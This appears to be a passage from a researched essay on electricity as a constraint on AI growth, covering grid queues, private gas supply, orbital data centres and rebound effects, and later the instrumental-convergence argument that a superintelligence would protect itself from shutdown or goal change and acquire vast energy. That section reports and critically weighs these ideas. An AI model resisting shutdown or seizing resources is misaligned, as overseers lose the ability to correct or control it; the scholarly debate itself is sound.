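- If it has twice as much as it needs, computing power must grow another 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years, so superintelligence arrives about four years late.
- If it has only three-quarters of what it needs, even human-level AI has to wait a little over a year.

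Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not as estimates. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite recent growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI computing capacity. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take little more than three years, and the machines would be ready long before the software. In this scenario, electricity could delay superintelligence only if the current building boom slowed a great deal.

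### If computing power grew more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon. This measures how long a person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's computing for research and training also grew at a steady rate. If algorithms improve only through experiments, halving the growth rate of computing power eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

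They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend suggests. These dates are projected from the trend as it stood in 2025, so the delays are more informative than the years.

The delays also depend on the assumption that research labour cannot replace experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out a software explosion from the start. Training computation and time horizons both grew steadily over the same years, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon rose fairly regularly with training computation. This supports their account of how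 training computation affects capability, but it doesn't show how much computing power it takes to discover a better method.

A pause in the growth of data centres would be better evidence, because computing power would stop growing while companies could still add researchers and improve their AI assistants. If the best algorithms kept improving at the old rate for several years, computing power could not have been the bottleneck, but a steep slowdown would suggest that it was.

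If computing power stopped growing, it would take time to see whether algorithms could keep improving at the same rate. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to all the computing power ever used for experiments, and that the amount used each year tripled annually until the pause and then stayed constant. Efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the first year after the pause, instead of threefold, and 4.3-fold over three years, instead of 27-fold. Outsiders would probably miss the first-year difference, since their estimates of the annual gain vary much more widely than that. Companies could also keep the number of experiments growing for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. A slowdown might reverse once researchers found methods suited to computers of a fixed size.

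AI companies could get an answer sooner, without a pause. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also randomising the amount of labour, using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected doubling researchers alone to help almost as much as doubling both, that would be evidence that algorithms could keep improving without many more chips or power stations.

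## Whether electricity limits AI today

Epoch AI based its figure of 30 gigawatts for the world's AI data centres on chip sales. It added up the maximum power of all the AI chips that the largest manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building. The result is the power the data centres would draw if all the chips ran at full speed at once. It doesn't show how much electricity they used, or whether some chips were not yet connected to power.

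Running at full power for a year, 30 gigawatts of data centres would use 263 terawatt-hours. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that all data centres, including those that store photographs or process payments, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. It projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. AI is the fastest-growing part of data centres' consumption. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the Italian telecoms company TIM's summary of another IEA report, says consumption grew 17% in 2025 for data centres as a whole and 50% for those dedicated to AI.

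Much of the growth is in a few very large sites. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's computing capacity doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. These rates imply that computation per watt rose about 43% a year, close to the 40% trend in hardware efficiency.

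In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reported new IEA figures based partly on satellite images. The agency was tracking 93 large AI sites. Their total capacity had grown from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and should reach 50 when the sites are complete. The agency estimated the world's data centre capacity at 120 gigawatts and expected another 120 by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI.

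Forecasts for the United States differ more. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, projected that American AI capacity would grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Ostrovsky says demand could reach 100 gigawatts if the trend continues, not far below the 120 gigawatts that American industry used on average in 2025. EPRI's starting point of 5 gigawatts looks too low. If chips sold by the end of 2025 needed 30 gigawatts worldwide, and a large share of them were in the United States, the country probably had well over 5 already.

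### What is in short supply

None of these forecasts requires more fuel or sunlight than the world has. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) agrees with Gillett that the American problem is delivering electricity, and traces it to how grid operators approve connections.

Before connecting a new power station or data centre, the grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the project added. If any line or substation would overload, the operator estimates the cost of upgrading it, and the developer decides whether to go ahead. When a developer withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies of projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed the withdrawn project's upgrades would be built. In one extreme case, a repeated study raised a wind farm's share of the upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm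 had already started running.

Joining the queue for a grid connection costs little, so developers request connections they may never use, sometimes in several places for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. In October 2025, requests to connect data centres to the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand from all customers is 85.9 gigawatts. The median wait to connect an American power station rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

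Equipment is scarce too. A large site needs transformers, which convert the high voltage of long-distance lines to lower voltages. Before the AI boom, a buyer waited two to two and a half years for one. The wait is now four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Manufacturers of large gas turbines also have long queues.

Demand for electricity varies through the day and the year, so America can have plenty at some times and none to spare at others. In 2024, 42% of the Texas grid's capacity went unused for half the time, according to Works in Progress. But a grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest night, and a data centre that runs constantly adds to demand at those times too.

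CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* measures the capacity that operators can rely on at peak demand. PJM, the largest American grid, counts 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity as reliable, 78% of a gas plant's, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. At those rates, 10 gigawatts of coal plants provide 8.4 gigawatts of reliable capacity, and replacing them would take about 65 gigawatts of solar panels. American power stations gained 172 gigawatts of rated capacity after 2010, but by this measure their reliable capacity stayed level or may even have fallen.

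### Why power might hold AI back

In 2025, CSIS described electricity as the binding constraint on American AI. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, faced waits of up to seven years for power. CSIS also said that the biggest technology companies couldn't get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned, and so cared more about getting power quickly than about its price. A power bottleneck would leave chips idle in this way, but the companies don't publish how many chips they have waiting, so outsiders can't tell how severe the shortage is.

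Kirsten Horton (2026), who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, makes the fullest recent case in *AI is going to run out of power*. She argues that the grid can't keep up even if the public accepts new data centres and manufacturers produce enough chips. Large gas turbines now commonly take more than five years to be delivered. She cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of American data centres due in 2026 were under construction. If capacity grew tenfold by 2030 and tenfold again by 2035, to 500 gigawatts, it would need more electricity each year than all American customers now buy.

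Horton also explains why manufacturers don't build more factories. Between 2000 and 2005, power companies added more than 200 gigawatts of generating capacity to American grids, but the demand they expected didn't appear. ABB, one of the largest makers of transformers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff in 2005. Manufacturers who remember this want to be sure that orders will last before they expand. Horton therefore wants AI companies to start paying now for the infrastructure they will need in the 2030s. Her argument depends on growth continuing at the present rate. The tenfold rise to 2030 starts from the same 5 gigawatts as EPRI's forecast, so the true multiple is probably smaller, though 50 gigawatts would be just as hard to supply.

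Mills (2026), in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, quotes Jason Tofsky, head of digital infrastructure banking at the investment bank Goldman Sachs: "Power is probably the forever bottleneck." The bank expects data centres worldwide to need 170% more power in 2030 than in 2025. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed American power stations and batteries are waiting to connect to the grid, more than twice the capacity of those already running. Such queues are a poor guide to what developers will build. If developers withdrew 72% of that capacity, the same share they withdrew from past requests, about 730 gigawatts would remain.

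Some data centre projects have stalled for reasons that have little to do with power supply. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed since January 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. That opposition overlaps with the power problem, since residents object partly to higher electricity bills and to noisy, polluting gas turbines, but a new transmission line wouldn't persuade a town that didn't want the data centre.

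Pauses ordered by governments also differ from pauses forced by the grid. The utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres because its grid couldn't carry the load, according to NYU DRI. New York State imposed a moratorium on new data centres in July 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national one for sites above 20 megawatts. Their reasons include the safety of new AI models and the effect on jobs, according to Horton.

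Texas may follow New York, as its governor-elect has promised a freeze on data centres, according to a Fortune headline. A freeze in Texas would matter more than New York's because companies have chosen the state for its fast grid connections and plentiful land. Fortune also reported in August 2025 that China's AI industry takes its electricity supply for granted. Since chips need power in both countries, this suggests that the limit comes from how the United States plans and builds its grid.

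### Why developers might find the power anyway

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, writing for the same organisation in July 2026, thinks the United States will probably manage to supply its data centres. The main reason is that electricity costs much less than the chips it runs.

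By a rough estimate, electricity is about 12% of the yearly cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Works in Progress gives a cost of well over $40 billion and a peak draw of 1.2 gigawatts. Running at that level all year, the site would use 10.5 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $1.05 billion at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the site and its equipment last five years, the $40 billion comes to $8 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total yearly cost by about 12%.

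Leaving the equipment idle for a year would waste $8 billion, while buying power at twice the usual price for that year would add only about $1 billion. This is why xAI, Musk's AI company, was willing to use expensive gas generators at its data centre in Memphis. The site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It had the first 140 megawatts of the data centre running in 122 days.

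CSIS treats the Memphis generators as evidence that power is the constraint, while Ostrovsky treats them as evidence that companies can get around it. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether the whole industry can do the same.

By 2026, companies were trying private power supplies on a much larger scale. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on data centres, reported that OpenAI was about to open a site in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment and no grid connection. More than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each will power it. Their combined capacity of over 2.1 gigawatts leaves a margin for cooling and breakdowns. Using small engines avoids the queue for large turbines. If the site runs as planned, it will show that a private supply can work at that size, which many energy experts doubted.

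But one large site doesn't show that dozens of others could get the same equipment. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* found from satellite images that many projects with their own gas supply were still at an early stage. Demand from AI data centres also changes suddenly, for example when thousands of chips pause together, and generators have difficulty following these swings. New gas plants won't add much power to the grid soon, either. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 gigawatts of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028.

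Solar panels and batteries are quicker to manufacture. Ostrovsky expects them to help but notes that most batteries run down within hours. Horton thinks they could supply a 100-megawatt site but not one of several gigawatts, because any large private network still needs high-voltage transformers. This need for transformers is a serious objection to the claim that developers can build at any size in two years. It applies less to gas sites already under construction, whose owners may have ordered transformers long ago.

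The cheapest new supply may come from using the existing grid differently. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could accommodate another 76 gigawatts if data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity by cutting back when demand was highest. That is equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year, though in practice a site would reduce its load partially over more hours. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that slower and less reliable AI services on a few hot days would be a small sacrifice. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* makes a similar case for flexible demand, which seems inconsistent with the same bank's talk of a permanent bottleneck.

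Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A company has to pause a training run without losing progress, or shift users' requests to another region, and the grid operator has to trust it to reduce its power use on time. The estimate also shows only that the grid has spare capacity in most hours, so developers would still need lines and transformers where they want to build.

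A single frontier training run might need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest American power station generates about 7. Developers could split the run among several sites connected by fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

If the workarounds failed and a developer missed one year's doubling of power, its progress would be delayed by about two and a half months. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, doubling the training computation adds about 0.12 units (0.168 × ln 2), and the best models have been gaining 0.55 units a year. Missing three doublings in a row would mean a delay of seven or eight months. The delay would be longer if less computing power also meant fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress. So power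 could be the most urgent problem for data-centre builders and still, for a year or two, make only a modest difference to the best models' capabilities.

### Chips, memory and money

Other shortages may slow construction before electricity does. Despite the boom, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its projection for 2030 close to the 2025 projection because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. *Datová centra spotřebovávají elektřinu rychleji, než ji USA dokážou vyrábět*, a November 2026 article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, reported that the shortage of chips and memory was expected to ease in late 2027 or early 2028, while the electricity problem could last longer. If that is right, chips may limit many sites more than power does now, and power will become the tighter limit as chip production catches up.

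The same article summarises a report in which the company Howden estimates that data centres' energy needs are growing by 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%. Howden concludes that up to 58% of the power would have to come from outside the public grid for construction to continue at the present pace without adding to the strain. Comparing the two growth rates exaggerates the problem somewhat, because data centres are still a small part of total demand. If they made up 5% of a grid's load, 19% annual growth in their demand would require the grid to grow by only about 1% a year.

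Money could run short as well. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to borrow or use savings. Goldman Sachs expects the biggest data-centre companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than its estimate for 2026, according to Mills. Lenders will provide that money only while they expect AI to earn enough to repay it. The IEA describes the growth of data centres as sensitive to market sentiment and interest rates.

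AI companies can be short of different inputs in different places. A company in Virginia may have chips but no grid connection, while one in Texas has its own generators but is waiting for memory. Delays in getting power also raise the cost of capital, because lenders have to wait longer for a site to earn anything. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes the power problem as one of timing, and the evidence mostly supports that. AI companies plan in months, but utilities need years to build lines and factories need years to make transformers.

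### Data centres in orbit

Musk's plan to put the chips in space would avoid the grid. SpaceX's *STARMIND* describes a satellite with a 70-metre wingspan that carries an average of 120 kilowatts of computing and sends its results to Earth by laser. SpaceX hopes to start producing thousands of these satellites as soon as late 2027.

A gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 of these satellites. SpaceX has sought permission for a million, which would provide about 120 gigawatts, four times what the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. But a first batch of 1,000 would add only 0.12 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the power of OpenAI's site in Shackelford County.

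The physics of powering data centers in space is sound. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a semiconductor researcher's estimate that a gigawatt needs about one square kilometre of solar panels. The true figure is probably higher, because sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1.36 gigawatts per square kilometre, and panels that convert 30% of it would have to cover about 2.5 square kilometres. Some experts in the article also worry about the time satellites spend in the Earth's shadow, but SpaceX plans to use orbits that stay above the boundary between day and night, where a satellite is in sunlight nearly all the time.

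Cooling is difficult in space, despite the cold, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. At 60 °C, a surface radiates at most about 700 watts per square metre. Radiating 120 kilowatts therefore takes at least 170 square metres of surface, or about 86 square metres of panel that radiates from both sides. A satellite of the size SpaceX describes has room for that. The company says its satellites will use a tenth as much power for cooling as data centres on the ground. On Epoch AI's figures, cooling, lighting and power conversion together take 29% of a data centre's electricity, so the satellites would save at most that much even if they used no power for any of the three.

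The greater difficulty is cost. At the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX claims, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh about 14,000 tons. Launching a kilogram still costs thousands of dollars, and at $2,000 per kilogram, putting a gigawatt into orbit would cost about $29 billion. A data centre on Earth with a gigawatt of computing equipment draws about 1.4 gigawatts, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost $6 billion over five years. Launch prices would have to fall to about $430 per kilogram for the launch to cost no more than the electricity it saved, and that excludes the cost of the satellites.

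SpaceX is developing Starship, its large reusable rocket, to make launches that cheap. Jeff Thornburg, who led development of the rocket's engine and now runs another space company, told Sharon Goldman that a properly working system was at least three to five years away and that mass production would come after 2030. As of February 2026, only one startup had flown an Nvidia H100 on a satellite. Orbital data centres might eventually make sense for companies that can't get power on the ground at any price, but they can do very little to relieve the power shortage of the next few years.

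### Whether efficiency reduces consumption

If AI needed less electricity per answer, the grid might not have to grow so fast, but answers would also be cheaper, so people would ask for more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in many more places. A rebound large enough to raise total consumption is called the Jevons paradox.

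The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price. Let η be the number of answers a system produces per joule. If the price of an answer falls in proportion to the energy it takes, then

> price ∝ 1/η
>
> answers ∝ price^(−ε) = η^ε
>
> energy = answers ÷ η ∝ η^(ε − 1)

If efficiency rises tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, people ask for about 32 times as many answers and total energy use rises 3.2-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, they ask for 3.2 times as many and energy use falls to about a third. With an elasticity of exactly 1, total energy use stays the same. A research lab that always spends its whole computing budget has an elasticity of 1, because when the price of computation falls to a tenth, it buys ten times as much.

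The rule works only if the whole price falls in proportion to the energy. That is roughly true when a better algorithm produces an answer with a tenth of the operations, because the company then needs a tenth of the chips and electricity. But if a new chip did the same work for the same purchase price with a tenth of the electricity, it would lower the cost of an answer by only about 10%, assuming electricity made up the same share of the cost as at Abilene.

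| Elasticity | Energy use after a tenfold gain in algorithms | Energy use after a tenfold gain in the chip's electricity use alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 320% | 12% |

Better algorithms should therefore produce a large rebound through prices if demand is elastic, but saving electricity alone should produce little. Where power is the bottleneck, though, saving electricity can still cause a large rebound. A company with a fixed 100-megawatt connection and plenty of money will add chips as they become more efficient, getting more computation from the same amount of electricity.

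Investors had to guess at this elasticity when DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could train a strong model. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion. Shares in two American power companies also fell, Constellation's by more than a fifth and Vistra's by more than a quarter. Investors seem to have reasoned that if AI needed less computation, it would need fewer chips and power stations. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox and predicted that people would use AI much more as it became cheaper.

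Electricity consumption rose over the next two years, as Nadella had expected, so the investors who sold were wrong about total demand, at least over that period. AI data centres used about 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and EPRI and Epoch AI still expected models to keep growing after the new savings in computation. CSIS had told policymakers to look past such "short-term perturbations".

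DeepSeek's efficiency may not have caused the increase. Companies had ordered many of the chips and sites before January 2025, and AI also became more useful, so people would have wanted more of it even at the same price. The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew about twentyfold between 2023 and June 2026, by Ostrovsky's figures, and many used a free version, so the price they paid never changed. A Jevons paradox requires consumption to be higher than it would have been without the efficiency gain, and nobody can observe what it would have been.

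Google's figures show how misleading a simple calculation can be. In August 2025, the company reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year before. If the whole industry had improved that much while its electricity use rose 50%, it would have been doing about 50 times as much work. Solving the rebound rule for ε would then give

> ε = 1 + ln 1.5 ÷ ln 33 ≈ 1.12

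That is just enough for a Jevons paradox. But the calculation attributes all the growth in use to lower prices, when some of it came from better models, new customers and new kinds of work, so the true elasticity could easily be below 1. The median text prompt also leaves out the heaviest users. A coding agent that reads thousands of lines and works for an hour can use far more energy than a short question, so energy per median prompt can fall while the average customer uses more energy.

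Another reason for caution is that past forecasts of electricity demand have been too high. In the early 2000s, American power companies built more than 200 gigawatts of plants, expecting growth that didn't come. American electricity use stayed almost flat from 2005 to 2023, according to Works in Progress, even as the economy and the internet grew. Some energy analysts warn that utilities are now repeating the mistake, and that households could end up paying for gas plants that AI never needs. The warning is fair for forecasts to 2035, which extrapolate far ahead from a few years of rapid growth. It applies less to the next two or three years, because companies have already bought many of the chips and begun building the sites.

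## Whether a superintelligence would seek vast amounts of energy

Companies decide how much electricity AI uses today, and they want that electricity because they can sell what the AI produces. A superintelligence might make that decision for itself. It could want energy either to become more intelligent or to do more with the intelligence it already has.

Using more energy soon becomes an inefficient way to get more intelligent. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, ten times the training computation adds about 0.39 units. The Sun emits about 10¹⁶ times the 30 gigawatts that the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. With the same chips and methods, a training run using the Sun's whole output would therefore gain about 6.2 units over a run using all those data centres, or six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better algorithms have been adding about 0.3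 units a year, and at that pace they would bring the same gain in 21 years. Neither extrapolation is reliable that far, and the size of the gain depends on how capability is measured. By the same researchers' fit to task length, the Sun's output would make the longest task an AI could manage billions of times as long. Still, a machine trying to become more intelligent would have good reason to improve its algorithms before seeking vast amounts of energy.

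A superintelligence might not seek more intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge. He also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

Acting on the world can take far more energy than thinking about it. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 3.9 terawatt-hours, about the same as 28 training runs of 140 gigawatt-hours each. A better algorithm can shorten a calculation but can't reduce the minimum energy needed for that acceleration.

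### The argument from instrumental convergence

The usual argument that a superintelligence would want vast amounts of energy doesn't depend on what it is trying to achieve. Omohundro (2008), an American computer scientist, argued that almost any sufficiently capable system would come to want the same few things. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, because those means help with nearly all of the goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess-playing robot as his example and reasoned roughly as follows:

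1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to achieve it.
2. An improvement to its own software or hardware pays off for as long as it runs, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. A system that examines itself will remove such faults until it ranks all outcomes on one consistent scale, its utility function.
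4. A robot that someone has switched off, or given another goal, wins no more games of chess. It will therefore protect both itself and its goal.
5. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, so it will try to acquire them.

The chess robot would seek energy only as a means to playing chess. It would use computers to plan its moves, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors. It also has reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from using them. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because the robot wants these resources only as a means to its goal. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

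Intelligence wouldn't necessarily make the robot stop. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that nearly any level of that skill could be combined with nearly any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach.

He also argues that getting more energy would eventually take so little effort that almost any use would justify it. Someone who could build a spacecraft that copies itself would need to build only the first one, and its descendants could settle much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to compute better plans for it and to defend it. Impatience wouldn't stop the expansion either, because an agent that gives little weight to what happens in 100 million years gives equally little weight to the resources needed to launch a probe then.

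*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model of a universe divided into separate regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region but could use spare resources there and eventually get them all back with a surplus. A solar panel, for example, takes energy to make but eventually produces more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a cheap lunch, and they prove that adding one never leaves the agent worse off. If its best plan elsewhere needs the surplus, the agent will carry out the cheap lunch. In this model, people are safe from this only if the agent values the state of the region they live in, and even that may not be enough.

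The proof shows only that an agent is never worse off with the extra resources, so an agent with no use for them could equally well leave the region alone. The model also assumes that nobody has to guard resources and that acquiring them provokes nobody the agent hasn't accounted for. Both assumptions might hold for energy on the scale of a star if the agent had no rivals, but the model doesn't establish that any real machine would be in that position.

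### When more energy isn't worth having

Bostrom argues that even a robot that only wants to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its work, because it could never be quite certain it had made 32 good ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake and each inspection cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. After ten inspections the chance is one in a trillion, so an eleventh can reduce it by at most that much. The robot continues only if inspecting sacrifices less than a trillionth of what it cares about. Bostrom accepts this condition. He says the robot would continue only if it had no better use of its time and inspecting had no relevant downside. A limited goal therefore leads to unlimited acquisition only if the agent sees no downside to acquiring more.

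Seeking vast amounts of energy has drawbacks for most agents. Bostrom says that an agent without cheap space technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and that one with equally powerful rivals may find that they have already claimed the resources it wants. He adds that nobody fully understands how superintelligences would behave if they suspected that others existed. An AI that started building power stations without permission would also alert the people who could still switch it off.

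Several earlier critics thought that a powerful AI would have better options than taking what it wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Waser and Hall, who argued that cooperation and trade are so beneficial that intelligent systems would become ethical, and Tipler, who thought resources so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force. Tipler has a point about how little an agent would give up by sparing humanity, because Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light. An agent that cared even slightly about leaving people their sunlight could easily do so, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to.

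The step from wasteful preferences to a single utility function (3) is also open to doubt. An inconsistent agent loses resources only if its inconsistency makes it cycle between options or someone exploits it. Bostrom says an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker may lose little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort. A machine that did each task it was given and then stopped would have no lasting goal that a star's energy could advance.

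*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, questions the instrumental convergence thesis. It considers what a rational agent called Sia would probably do if her desires were chosen at random. It concludes that we shouldn't think she is more likely than not to make choices that promote her own survival, enhance her mind or acquire resources. If her desires are random, she is as likely to dislike a world in which she owns a power station as to like it.

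The paper does find three ways in which rationality biases Sia's choices, including a preference for options that leave her more choices later. Defenders of the thesis can build on this, because they claim that energy is useful for many goals, not that most agents would want it for its own sake. A driver who hasn't yet chosen a destination still has reason to fill the tank. The argument then depends on how often extra energy gives an agent options it has a use for, and on how many it removes, for example by starting a conflict. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and on tasks that people want done, rather than picking their goals at random, so odds calculated for random desires may not apply to those systems.

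A superintelligence that wanted vast amounts of energy might also be unable to get it. Bostrom takes humanity's rise as evidence that a small increase in brainpower can bring a huge increase in power over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, notes for a group reading his later book on the subject, reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power.

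### Efficiency and goals without a limit

If a superintelligence could do its thinking with a thousandth of the energy, one might expect it to want a thousandth as much. This is true only if it has a fixed amount of thinking to do. Let η be the number of operations it gets from a joule, E the energy it acquires, and *c* what each joule costs it, measured in the same units as its goal. An agent that values each doubling of its computation equally would choose E to maximise

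> ln(ηE) − cE

The best choice is E = 1/c. This doesn't depend on η, so the agent wants the same amount of energy however efficient its machines become. An agent that values every operation equally maximises ηE − cE instead. It wants no energy if η is less than c and all it can get if η is greater, so a gain in efficiency that raises η above c can make it want to surround the Sun.

| What the agent values | Energy it seeks after a tenfold gain in efficiency |
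|---|---|
| A fixed amount of computation | a tenth as much |
| Each doubling of computation equally | the same |
| Each operation equally | all it can get, if a joule is now worth its cost |

This is the rebound rule, with demand coming from a goal instead of from customers. It explains why the abstract in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) can list both using resources efficiently and acquiring more of them. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains from both, since it can use each joule it saves to make more paperclips.

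Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reaches a similar result without giving the AI any such goal. In his thought experiment, superintelligent systems run companies in an almost unregulated market. Companies grow by reinvesting their earnings, so those that keep the most after wages, payments to owners, depreciation and taxes expand at the expense of the rest. Competition therefore favors growth, whatever the programmers intended. Extremely advanced technology would make each company very efficient, but Pueyo thinks this could well lead to an extreme rebound and widespread ecological damage.

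Pueyo also argues that such an economy would be short of energy in particular, because machines with enough energy and knowledge could recover scattered minerals and manufacture substitutes for scarce plants and animals. Every other shortage would then become a shortage of energy. Nobody knows whether technology could go that far, and he calls the uncertainty in his scenarios vast. But his point about selection doesn't depend on it. Where many AI systems compete, those that seek energy may come to own most of it, even if most systems never sought any. That wouldn't apply to a single superintelligence without competitors, or to companies under a government that limited their growth.

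### Taking Mercury apart

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how quickly machines could surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm made from the planet Mercury. Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity requires about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 78 minutes. But Mercury intercepts so little sunlight that gathering this energy on its surface would take more than 300,000 years. In their plan, each batch of collectors powers the construction of the next, which avoids this delay.

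The machines start with one square kilometre of collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, a tenth of that energy lifts material into space, half of Mercury's material is suitable for making collectors, and each batch takes five years to build and position. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts, which leaves 0.3 gigawatts for lifting. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the machines lift 34 kilograms a second. Half of that becomes collectors weighing about 3.9 kilograms per square metre. In five years the machines make nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors.

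Six such cycles multiply the area by about 10¹⁷, and surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would require an area of 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the whole job would take 31 years, with most of the material leaving Mercury in the last four.

The result depends on machines that can mine, refine, build and repair without human help, and nobody has made such machines. It depends less on how fast they work. If each batch took 50 years instead of five, the same calculation would give a little over two centuries. Building the swarm would also take very little energy compared with what it would collect. Even with all the assumed losses, lifting the material would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in 39 hours.

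Such a swarm could run 3.8 × 10²² of Sharma's brain-equivalents, but it would work poorly as a single brain because light takes more than six minutes to cross it, so a thought that needed signals from both sides would be very slow. It would be better suited to running enormous numbers of separate minds, or calculations that divide into pieces. It could also send machines elsewhere. In one of Armstrong and Sandberg's scenarios, six hours of the Sun's output would launch probes towards every galaxy still within reach. The *Superintelligence 8* notes give Bostrom's estimate that the matter and energy available to such an expansion could support at least 10⁸⁵ operations, or 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives.

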